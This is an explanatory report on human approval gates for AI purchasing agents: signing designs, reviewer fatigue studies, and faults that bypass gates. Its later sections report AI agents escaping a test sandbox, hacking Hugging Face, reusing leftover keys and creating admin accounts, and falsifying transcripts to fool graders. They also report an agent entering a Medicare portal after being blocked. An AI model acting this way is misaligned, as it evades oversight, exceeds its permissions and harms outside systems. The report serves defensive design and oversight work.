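Sato suggests using an existing standard for exchanging security alerts. A's gateway would send B's gateway a signed notice of the pause, and B's gateway would continue the escalation on its side. Sato leaves the details to a later document, and they will be difficult to settle. The notice is only information unless B has to stop whenever A pauses, but requiring B to stop would let A tie up B's stock for as long as it likes. Sato warns that even within one organisation, anyone who can trigger a hold can block work, so the gateway must limit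 how often an agent triggers one.

B could also infer from the notice that the order is larger than A's agent is allowed to place alone, and B's agent could use that against A in the next negotiation.

For the pump order, a simpler arrangement would do. A's gateway could tell B that A will answer by 15:00, and B could decide whether to hold the pumps until then. The firms would only need to agree on what happens if A misses the deadline. A wouldn't have to reveal who is deciding or why.

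### Five designs compared

The five designs below differ most in who signs and in whether both firms take part.

| Design | Who signs | What the signature covers | If nobody answers | Both firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| counter-sign (Kumaresan) | Each approver, with a personal key | A decision on one signed request | The default in the request applies, with a signed record | Allows several approvers, but one organisation vouches for their keys |
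| EP authorization receipts (Schrock) | Each approver, preferably with a key on a personal device | Digest of the exact terms, policy, expiry and single-use number | The request expires for good | Allows several approvers, but each organisation keeps its own list of keys |
| Bilateral attestation (Mih) | Each firm | The request and the reply to it | The request lapses, and A can record that B didn't sign | Yes, though no person has to decide |
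| CHAP (Shahid and colleagues) | Each participant, if the operator turns signing on | Each message, including approvals and edits | A preset answer applies to short questions during a task | Can span organisations |
| A2H (Twilio) | The person, with a passkey on a phone or computer | The answer to one request | The request has a time limit, five minutes in Twilio's example | Approval by several people is planned for a later version |

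For A and B, Schrock's receipts link a manager to an order most tightly, and Mih's exchange is the only one of the five designed for two firms that don't trust each other. Combining the receipts with the exchange would come closest to a two-sided gate. CHAP suits firms that want to study how people change their agents' work, and A2H is mainly a way to reach someone on whatever channel they use.

None of them is an established standard. The designs by Sato, Schrock, Kumaresan and Mih are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and which the IETF does not endorse. A draft lasts at most six months unless its author renews it, and should be cited only as work in progress. Sato intends the draft for the standards track, but its IETF page shows that no part of the organisation has adopted it. CHAP comes from the company Brightbeam AI, and A2H is Twilio's specification.

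The evidence of use is mostly software the designers wrote themselves. Schrock's project has three programs for checking receipts, which agree on a published set of tests but share one code repository. Someone outside the project has also run the published material. A separate group, COSA, announced in July 2026 that it would write its own version from the specification, but had not finished when Schrock published the draft. Formal proofs cover the basic rules, such as that nobody can use an approval twice, but not the device's signing step or the list of keys.

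Shahid and colleagues offer two implementations of CHAP, in different programming languages, that support the same 39 operations and pass the same tests. They consider it ready for experiments and early pilots, but not yet a stable standard. Twilio has published a demonstration of approval with a passkey. Kumaresan provides a working implementation with test cases, and changed the format after its first version because a compromised delivery service could have forged the receipts. Mih's draft does not yet define the message format, so two firms couldn't build compatible software from it alone.

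Tests like these can show that two programs interpret an approval the same way, but not whether A's manager makes better decisions with one design than with another.

A and B don't have to wait for a standard, because digests and digital signatures are old and widely available. The firms' standing agreement could specify one order form, one way of computing its digest, and the managers whose signatures count.

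## What human reviewers catch and miss

A's gateway can hold the pump order, show the purchasing manager its exact terms and block anything she didn't sign, but it can't make her notice that the pumps are cast iron. In the earlier examples, the manager was assumed to catch 70% of mistakes, but in a trial with 1,053 people, reviewers caught fewer than 14% of dangerous commands.

### Bainbridge's ironies

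The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), described the underlying problem in factories and aircraft. Engineers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, and then leave the operators whatever the engineers couldn't automate. The operators mostly watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs. Both tasks are hard for someone who no longer runs the process.

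Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it an "impossible task" to monitor a computer that was installed because it decides faster and better than a person. The monitor can't check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

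A gate makes review somewhat easier because the order waits while A's manager reads it. But if 99 in 100 requests are fine, she has to stay alert for a problem that rarely appears.

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents. They summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise agents for long periods lose the attention and skill that supervision requires. The reviewer is often also the agent's user, so she must judge its steps while trying to finish her own work. The agent also produces plans and messages faster than she can read them.

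Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on whether users approve of their work. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries, which may make the next reviewer less careful. The risk is plausible, but the paper does not measure the whole loop.

### Trusting the agent's answer

Automation bias can make people accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or do nothing because the machine gave no warning. A's manager might approve cast-iron pumps because the agent recommended them, or overlook the 150 pumps at the closed site because the agent didn't mention them.

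*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion they were given was wrong. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

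The researchers simulated the AI system, so the experiment doesn't show how radiologists behave with a tool they use every day. Professionals don't always follow AI advice. In a real-world trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but it can't show whether they would have caught a wrong assessment.

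People defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. It adds that explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A's manager can check the metal by opening B's offer, but she has to telephone the warehouse to check the stock, so she is more likely to take the agent's word on the stock.

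An attacker can exploit the same trust. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with help from an agent the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the attack. These people were doing their own work, without a formal gate, but A's manager is in a similar position if someone outside A has misled her agent.

### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

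Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as requests accumulate. The most data on it comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask users to approve its commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

That figure comes from ordinary use and doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of commands if 98% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. This suggests they read plans more closely, although plans also contain more to disagree with.

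The trial gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

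The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, checks each action. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. A's manager can't assume she will catch whatever the software misses.

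Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. The post reports that auto mode's business users ship about 25% more code changes. It doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the trial, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have cared less than a developer at work, but knowing about the evaluation may also have made them more careful. The decline over a session is harder to interpret, because people who click through prompts quickly also see more of them.

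Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own mode and a language model graded the harm.

Three smaller studies found higher detection rates:

- Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each. Half of the requests broke an instruction that the user had given earlier.
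- Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task.
- Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of them, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks.

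| Study | What was wrong | How often it came up | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A clearly dangerous command | Once in a session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden defect in code | 2 tasks in 6 | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | An action that broke the user's instruction | 6 requests in 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approving every action | An action beyond the task | 7 actions in 18 | 59.6% |

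Reviewers did worst where faults were rarest. The tasks differ too much to prove that rarity was the cause, but that explanation would fit Bainbridge's point about displays on which little happens. A real purchasing gate probably resembles Anthropic's trial in how rarely faults occur. Yan's figure also combines approvals given through inattention with approvals people meant to give. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 88% of the people who approved every action allowed it, perhaps because they were glad of the help.

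The detection rate affects where A should set its spending limit. A $10 review pays for itself on orders above about $7,100 at the 70% detection rate assumed earlier, but only on orders above about $36,800 at 13.6%.

### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness means perceiving and understanding the circumstances of a decision. Bainbridge observed that plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A's manager decides ten minutes after opening the request, which follows three days of her agent comparing suppliers. She may not know that the agent dropped a better supplier on the second day because it misread a delivery date.

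The manager may not feel that anything is missing, either. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Agent A therefore can't use a manager's confidence to decide which approvals to check again.

Time spent was a better sign. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the difference is the time it took to repair the code.

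Seeing a failure may make people more alert, but not for long, so a manager who catches one bad order may be no more careful two days later. When a task with a hidden defect came right after one with a visible failure, the programmers resolved 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved one of 11. Those groups had only 12 and six people, and the study found no overall difference between defects before and after a visible failure.

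Following the agent throughout would help a reviewer keep track of its work, but it takes effort. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs avoided the tricks more often in 14 of 16 tasks. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and they lost awareness of other things. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often skipped the agent's reasoning because there was too much of it. One said that following it too closely defeated the purpose of having an agent.

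### Losing the skill to judge

A purchasing manager who has bargained over pumps for 15 years knows that $625 is too much for a cast-iron one, but a successor who has only approved an agent's orders may not recognize that the price is too high.

Bainbridge explained that such knowledge fades because people recall what they often use, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. An experienced operator who spends years monitoring may therefore lose their skill. The first people to monitor an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and Bainbridge worried that later generations would lack those skills.

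More skilled reviewers seem to catch more faults. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in the programming language resolved 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice at delegating doesn't seem to replace knowledge of the work.

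It is less certain whether approving agents' work erodes reviewers' knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of deskilling and an early finding of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Answering the question would require following people at approval gates over several years, which none of this research does.

People might instead adapt to agents, just as they learned which search results to trust. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan. But there is some evidence that people adapt. After the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* saw the results of their first three tasks, they resolved 51.4% of the hidden defects in the second round, up from 27.8% in the first. Practice may explain part of the gain, but feedback probably helped.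 A's manager may get no feedback. If 150 surplus pumps sit in a yard for a year, she will learn that she approved them only if somebody tells her.

### Pressure to keep work moving

If A's manager holds the order for a day, the operations manager will ask where the pumps are. If A's manager approves a bad order, the damage may appear only months later, and people may blame the agent or the supplier instead of her. She therefore has a reason to approve even when she is alert and knows the subject well.

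The evidence on time pressure comes mostly from interviews. One regular user of generative AI told Dissanayake and colleagues that being rushed meant caring only about finishing the task, even at lower quality. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, time pressure was one factor in how closely practitioners supervised their agents. Interviews can't measure how many more bad actions people approve under pressure.

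Some users switch the approval gate off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and in 80 of them automatic approval was part of the problem. Some users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, including some of the same ones, the prompts showed a command but not what it would do.

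### How many requests one person can handle

If scrutiny falls as requests accumulate, sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a model. The chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action is:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *ℓ* is the number of requests she has reviewed so far and *C* is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she catches everything up to the 25th request. By the 45th she catches 60%, and from the 65th on she catches 20%.

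Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, chosen mostly because they were hard to judge. Fixed rules gave the clear cases a risk score from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. The simulated gate escalated every action that scored at or above a threshold. A dangerous action could get through if its score was too low or the tired reviewer missed it. Turan then varied the threshold to find the safest setting.

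| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest setting was always below 100%. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it is not a finding about real people. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early in a session. The formula has no term for rest. Turan labelled two-thirds of the 125 actions dangerous, a far higher share than A's manager would see. Three simulated reviewers, all language models with different instructions, agreed only moderately on which actions were risky. The table therefore gives A a reason to limit requests, but not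 to aim for 64%.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with fewer parts. Let *H* be the number of harmful actions, *s* the share of them that the software escalates, and *d* the share of those that the reviewer catches. Then:

harmful actions stopped = *H* × *s* × *d*

Suppose that A's agents take 1,000 actions in a day and ten are harmful. If the software escalates 50 actions, including seven of the harmful ones, and the manager catches 80% of those seven, she stops 5.6 harmful actions (7 × 0.8). If it escalates all 1,000 and she catches 15% of the harmful ones, she stops 1.5 (10 × 0.15). In an eight-hour day, she would have almost ten minutes for each of 50 requests but only 29 seconds for each of 1,000.

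These numbers are illustrative, and the 80% rate is optimistic. With the rates from Anthropic's trial (17% early in a session and 5% after many prompts), the manager still stops more harmful actions when she reviews selectively (about 1.2) than when she reviews everything (about 0.5), but most get through either way.

The result also depends on how well the software selects actions for review. If it picked the 50 actions at random, it would escalate only 5% of the harmful ones, and a manager who caught 80% of those would stop 0.4. If her detection rate stayed at 15% regardless of load, reviewing everything would be better, because she would stop 1.5 harmful actions instead of 1.05. A should therefore measure what share of harmful actions its software escalates and whether its manager reads more carefully when she has fewer requests.

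Adding a reviewer at B doesn't solve the problem if both reviewers are tired. If each catches 15% of the faults that both can see, and their errors are independent, about 72% of those faults still get through.

A counterparty could also tire A's manager deliberately. In Turan's simulation, an attacker surrounds one malicious action with harmless ones. When the gate escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack didn't succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions. B's agent could have the same effect, even unintentionally, by sending dozens of small amendments to its offer. A should limit how many approval requests one supplier can trigger in a day and combine small amendments into a single decision.

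### Fewer requests and automated review

Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The worked case supports this, but Yan's experiment shows that sending reviewers fewer requests isn't enough.

Yan compared three arrangements. One group of participants approved every action, a second approved only the actions that a language model had escalated, and a third wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

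The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that wrote them blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group that reviewed every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. The comparison isn't fully randomized because Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone. Even so, A shouldn't assume that a manager who gets fewer requests will refuse more of the bad ones.

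A could also ask its manager to approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject far more plans than commands, so people may engage with plans better. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later action. A's manager might approve "buy 400 stainless steel pumps from B", and A might then fill in the order form with the part number for cast iron pumps. To catch that error, software would have to compare the form with the plan.

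Automated review has the strongest results. Besides auto mode's 89%, Hossain and colleagues report a detection rate of 89.2% for software that tracks where an agent's files come from, tested on 120 violations in their own benchmark. When the software could block actions, the share of runs in which one agent caused a forbidden effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Apollo Research, an independent firm, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic cases, and the classifier still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it.

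But automated review doesn't make the remaining requests easier to judge. Bainbridge warned that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. In Yan's second group, the language model escalated ten actions, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. The prompts used the same neutral wording for everyone, so explaining why the model had stopped the action might have helped.

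Software also can't check facts that nobody has recorded, such as the 150 pumps at the closed site. A should therefore use software to answer the questions that A's records can settle, and direct the manager to those that need her knowledge, such as whether A still needs 400 pumps.

### Clearer requests and deliberate friction

A better approval request can help reviewers catch more problems. Hossain and colleagues compared four versions of the request in a scenario like this one. A user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

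| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

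Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of arranging those facts is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two versions was 7.9 percentage points better, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the fault depended on several earlier steps, arranging the facts gave no advantage, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with either version.

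A could apply the same idea to its agent's message asking B to match firm D's $610 quote. The approval request might include the sentence "The agent read D's confidential quote before writing this message," so the manager wouldn't have to find that step in a log.

Deliberate friction makes the reviewer think before she can approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having her record her own view before she sees the agent's. A's manager might write "250 pumps, about $600 each", and the agent's order for 400 at $625 would then stand out. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking the reviewer what assumption her approval depends on. The manager would answer that she is assuming the stock record is correct, which might prompt her to call the warehouse.

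Li and colleagues found that effective warnings interrupt the user and are easy to verify. This favours showing the manager the two metals side by side over telling her to be careful. A compulsory wait is less promising, because she can spend it on something else. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. If A added a question to all 1,000 requests, the manager would soon answer it by habit, so it makes sense to reserve extra steps for the largest or least reversible orders.

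### Rotation, practice and separate roles

The support for rotating reviewers is mainly reasoning. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shifts and moving people between tasks, but don't report trying these measures at approval gates. The decline in Anthropic's trial suggests how much A might gain. If 20 people each reviewed 50 of the 1,000 actions and kept to the early rate of 17%, they would stop 1.7 of the ten harmful ones, compared with 0.5 for one person at 5%. That is a small gain for the time of 20 people, who would each need to know enough about A's purchasing to judge the orders. A new reviewer also needs time to learn what is going on.

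Rotation could protect reviewers' skill as well as their attention. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A's manager could negotiate one order in 20 herself. She would stay familiar with prices and suppliers, and A could compare the agent's deals with hers. Planting known errors among the requests she reviews could show when she needs a break, although Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a system's failure rate makes operators distrust it.

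Separating roles reduces the pressure on reviewers more than their fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers shouldn't benefit from the output they approve, and that employers shouldn't judge them by how much they approve. At A, the operations manager wants the pumps by the end of March, so the purchasing manager is a better choice of reviewer. She may know less about why A needs the pumps, but she can ask the operations manager for facts and still make the decision herself. The argument for separating roles is sensible, but no trial supports it either.

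### A person who answers for the decision

A has reason to keep a human reviewer even if software catches 89% of dangerous actions and people catch 14%, partly because detection is only one purpose of a gate. Somebody with authority over the budget still has to decide whether the $250,000 purchase is worth making. That person can explain the decision to the board or to B, and can change the rule if it produced a bad order. Some laws also require a human overseer.

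Bainbridge expected people to remain in automated systems partly because the public wouldn't accept high-risk systems without them. People also respond to circumstances that nobody wrote a rule for. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that this variability, which designers often treat as a defect, is indispensable. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

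The manager could be blamed for mistakes she had no fair chance to prevent. If A gives her 29 seconds for each of 1,000 requests, her name on an approval shows only that she clicked. To be meaningfully responsible, she needs to see each request before the agent acts, with enough time, access to the evidence and the power to refuse without penalty. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that if an agent asks after taking an irreversible action, the person has been notified but has no control.

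A can divide the responsibility according to what she is able to do. For the pump order, she reads the terms, calls the warehouse and is responsible for her decision to buy. She or another named manager is responsible for the rule that let through the 950 routine actions she never sees, and for checking a sample of them often enough to know whether the rule still works.

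## Exchanges that never reach the gate

A's purchasing manager can decide only on the requests that A's gateway sends her. When an agent splits an order or uses a forgotten permission, the gateway checks the action, but a weak rule lets it through. In other exchanges, the gateway receives nothing it could stop, or something other than the manager answers its request for approval.

| Fault | Example at A | Missing check | Control |
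|---|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | The stock agent, which may not buy, gets the purchasing agent to buy for it | Did whoever started the request have the authority? | Verify authority again at every step |
| Orphaned sub-agent | The manager ends the session, but a helper agent keeps contacting suppliers | Is the task still active? | A shutdown that reaches every sub-agent |
| Substrate escape | The agents settle the terms in a chat window on B's website | Does A govern this channel? | An allowed list of destinations |
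| False approval | An email assistant answers the approval request | Did the authorised person answer? | An approval channel that agents can't write to |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Several of these faults occurred together in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, its agents broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

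The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research wrote it. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

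The test had no approval gate. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, including a reviewing model that can block a risky action or ask the user about it. OpenAI relied on isolation instead.

Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of the behaviour. The test's 898 tasks include 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A should therefore let its purchasing agent report that it can't find 400 pumps at a sensible price, and treat that as an acceptable result.

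The incident can't show how often a purchasing agent would behave like this. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding its product's harness and instructions cut the models' tendency to compromise other systems by a factor of more than 100. METR's account is also limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact the report, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts.

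### Borrowed permission

Suppose A's stock agent may read stock records but may not buy anything. It notices a shortage and asks the purchasing agent to order 70 pumps for $43,750. The gateway receives an order from the purchasing agent that is below $50,000 and with an approved supplier, so it lets the order through.

Computer scientists call the purchasing agent in this example a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of an agent that lacks it. The gateway checked which agent was acting but not which one had made the request. Neither agent has to be malicious or even faulty for this to happen.

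The remedy is to attach the whole chain of requests to the order and check every link. If *P*₁ is the set of actions that the first agent may take, *P*₂ the set for the second, and so on, then:

permitted actions = *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ

The symbol ∩ means that only actions in every set are allowed. The stock agent may read records, and the purchasing agent may read records and buy. Together they may only read records, so the order goes to the manager. If she gets too many of these requests, she can let the stock agent start orders that are small and routine.

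The same rule covers requests from outside. If B's agent asks A's agent for a list of A's other suppliers, the chain starts with B, which has no right to read A's records. Checking only the permissions of A's agent would allow the disclosure, because A's agent can read those records.

The purchasing agent shouldn't be the one to report who asked, because it may have misunderstood or accepted a false claim. Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security*, warn that one misleading message can spread along a chain of delegation even if every agent is secure. They recommend giving each agent credentials for only the actions it needs.

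OpenAI's test environment lacked that separation. Many agents used the same credential for an internal store of software packages, and the store could reach parts of the network that the agents couldn't. Agents reached the internet by sending requests through it. After the store failed in early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the weak points it had found. Within days, agents had found another flaw in the store, and OpenAI later removed the store from the environment. Checking authority at each step helps only if the deputy's own software is sound, so it is safer to let the deputy reach only what it needs.

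### Sub-agents that keep running

A's purchasing agent might start three helper agents to collect quotes. At 11:30, A cancels the project and the manager ends the session. If the harness stops only the main agent, a helper can still accept a $40,000 offer at 11:45. The order is below the limit, so no request reaches the manager, who thinks everything has stopped.

METR found something similar in OpenAI's test, where agents had set up processes that sent information to the message board after the agents had stopped running. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that all workloads using the main model family were shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. This was a separate copy of a model, not a sub-agent, but it was probably missed for the same reason, which is that nobody had a full list of what was running.

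A can keep such a list by having the harness register every sub-agent under the task that started it, so that ending the task also ends its registered sub-agents. A should also give sub-agents credentials that expire after, say, ten minutes unless the main task renews them. A sub-agent missing from the register could then act for at most ten minutes after the task ended. However, a network fault lasting longer than ten minutes would also stop legitimate work.

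Stopping the processes isn't enough if they leave credentials behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. Before A reopens a project, it should cancel the old credentials and clear any storage its agents share.

Somebody also has to decide to stop the test. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the messages at the time.

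OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also building tools to halt every run of a given type, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the June alert also reached people in time. The 30-minute rule matters more because it makes pausing the default.

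A's shutdown can't stop B's agents. If A's enquiry led B's agent to order steel, that work continues until A tells B to stop. The firms could agree that a signed cancellation from A ends every task at B that began with A's enquiry, except for commitments B has already made to others.

### Channels that A doesn't govern

A's gateway covers email and the order form. Its agent also has a web browser for looking up pump specifications, and B's website has a sales chat. B's agent suggests finishing the discussion there, and A's agent offers $625 each for 400 pumps. The offer doesn't pass through the gateway. Even if only the order form is binding under the firms' agreement, B has learned what A is willing to pay.

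This is substrate escape, in which an exchange moves to a substrate (the set of systems that carries it) that the operator doesn't control. A's harness didn't check the destination. It should open connections only to destinations on an approved list and hold all others for a person to review.

OpenAI is making this change in its research systems by restricting outgoing connections, including those that pass through other services, to approved destinations and preventing workloads from changing their own network limits. The indirect routes matter because the package store was an approved destination. Before approving a destination, A should check whether the destination can forward messages elsewhere and whether other agents can leave messages there.

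It also helps to separate reading from acting, as Abuadbba and colleagues recommend. A could let its agent open B's product pages but not type anything into them. This works only if the agent's other permissions don't let it send messages anyway. According to METR, agents could post to the message board with only the permissions they needed to install software.

Relying on logs alone would probably be too slow. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages.

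Another OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files in June 2026 while researching medical spending. The files were on an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal had first blocked the agent from some of the information it was looking for. An allowed list might not have helped, because the agent had a legitimate reason to visit the portal.

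A refusal from an outside system could therefore be another trigger. After a refusal, A's harness could hold the agent's next request to that system until a person has looked at it. Expired links or mistyped references would cause many of these holds, so A might limit the rule to refusals that concern permission.

### Approvals that nobody gave

A's purchasing manager has an assistant agent that answers routine email. The gateway emails her an approval request for the $250,000 order, and the assistant replies "Approved". The reply comes from her account and A's log shows her name, but she has never seen the order.

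The gateway checked where the answer came from but not who gave it. It should accept approvals only through a channel that no agent can write to. A signature from the manager's own device would meet that requirement, but an email wouldn't.

Some designs add an oversight agent that enforces approvals. Abuadbba and colleagues consider impersonation of that agent especially dangerous, because approval is the last check before an action with serious consequences. They also advise accepting critical evidence only if it is signed or its origin is verified.

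An agent's own log is poor evidence of approval. METR's investigators found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the cases they found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out having missed better-hidden ones. But OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, since OpenAI supplied METR's transcripts, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

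Neither account describes a forged human approval. In the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling an automated scorer, not people. Still, if A's agent can write to the log, it could have written the entry "approved by purchasing manager, 11:30" itself, so the gateway should look for the manager's approval in a separate record.

A must also keep agents from editing its list of reviewers and their keys. During its response, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. For the same reason, B should get the manager's key from a person at A rather than through A's agent.

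### When operators have to tell each other

After an agent has crossed without approval, the other operator may not know that anything happened, in which case it depends on the agent's operator to tell it. In the Medicare case, the agent's operator took almost three months to do so.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (early 19 June in Canberra) | OpenAI's agent accesses the portal |
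| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the access |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister, and the breach doesn't come up |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency |
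| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator know |

The dates come from several accounts. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives the date of discovery. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays Guardian Australia's reporting, describes the meeting.

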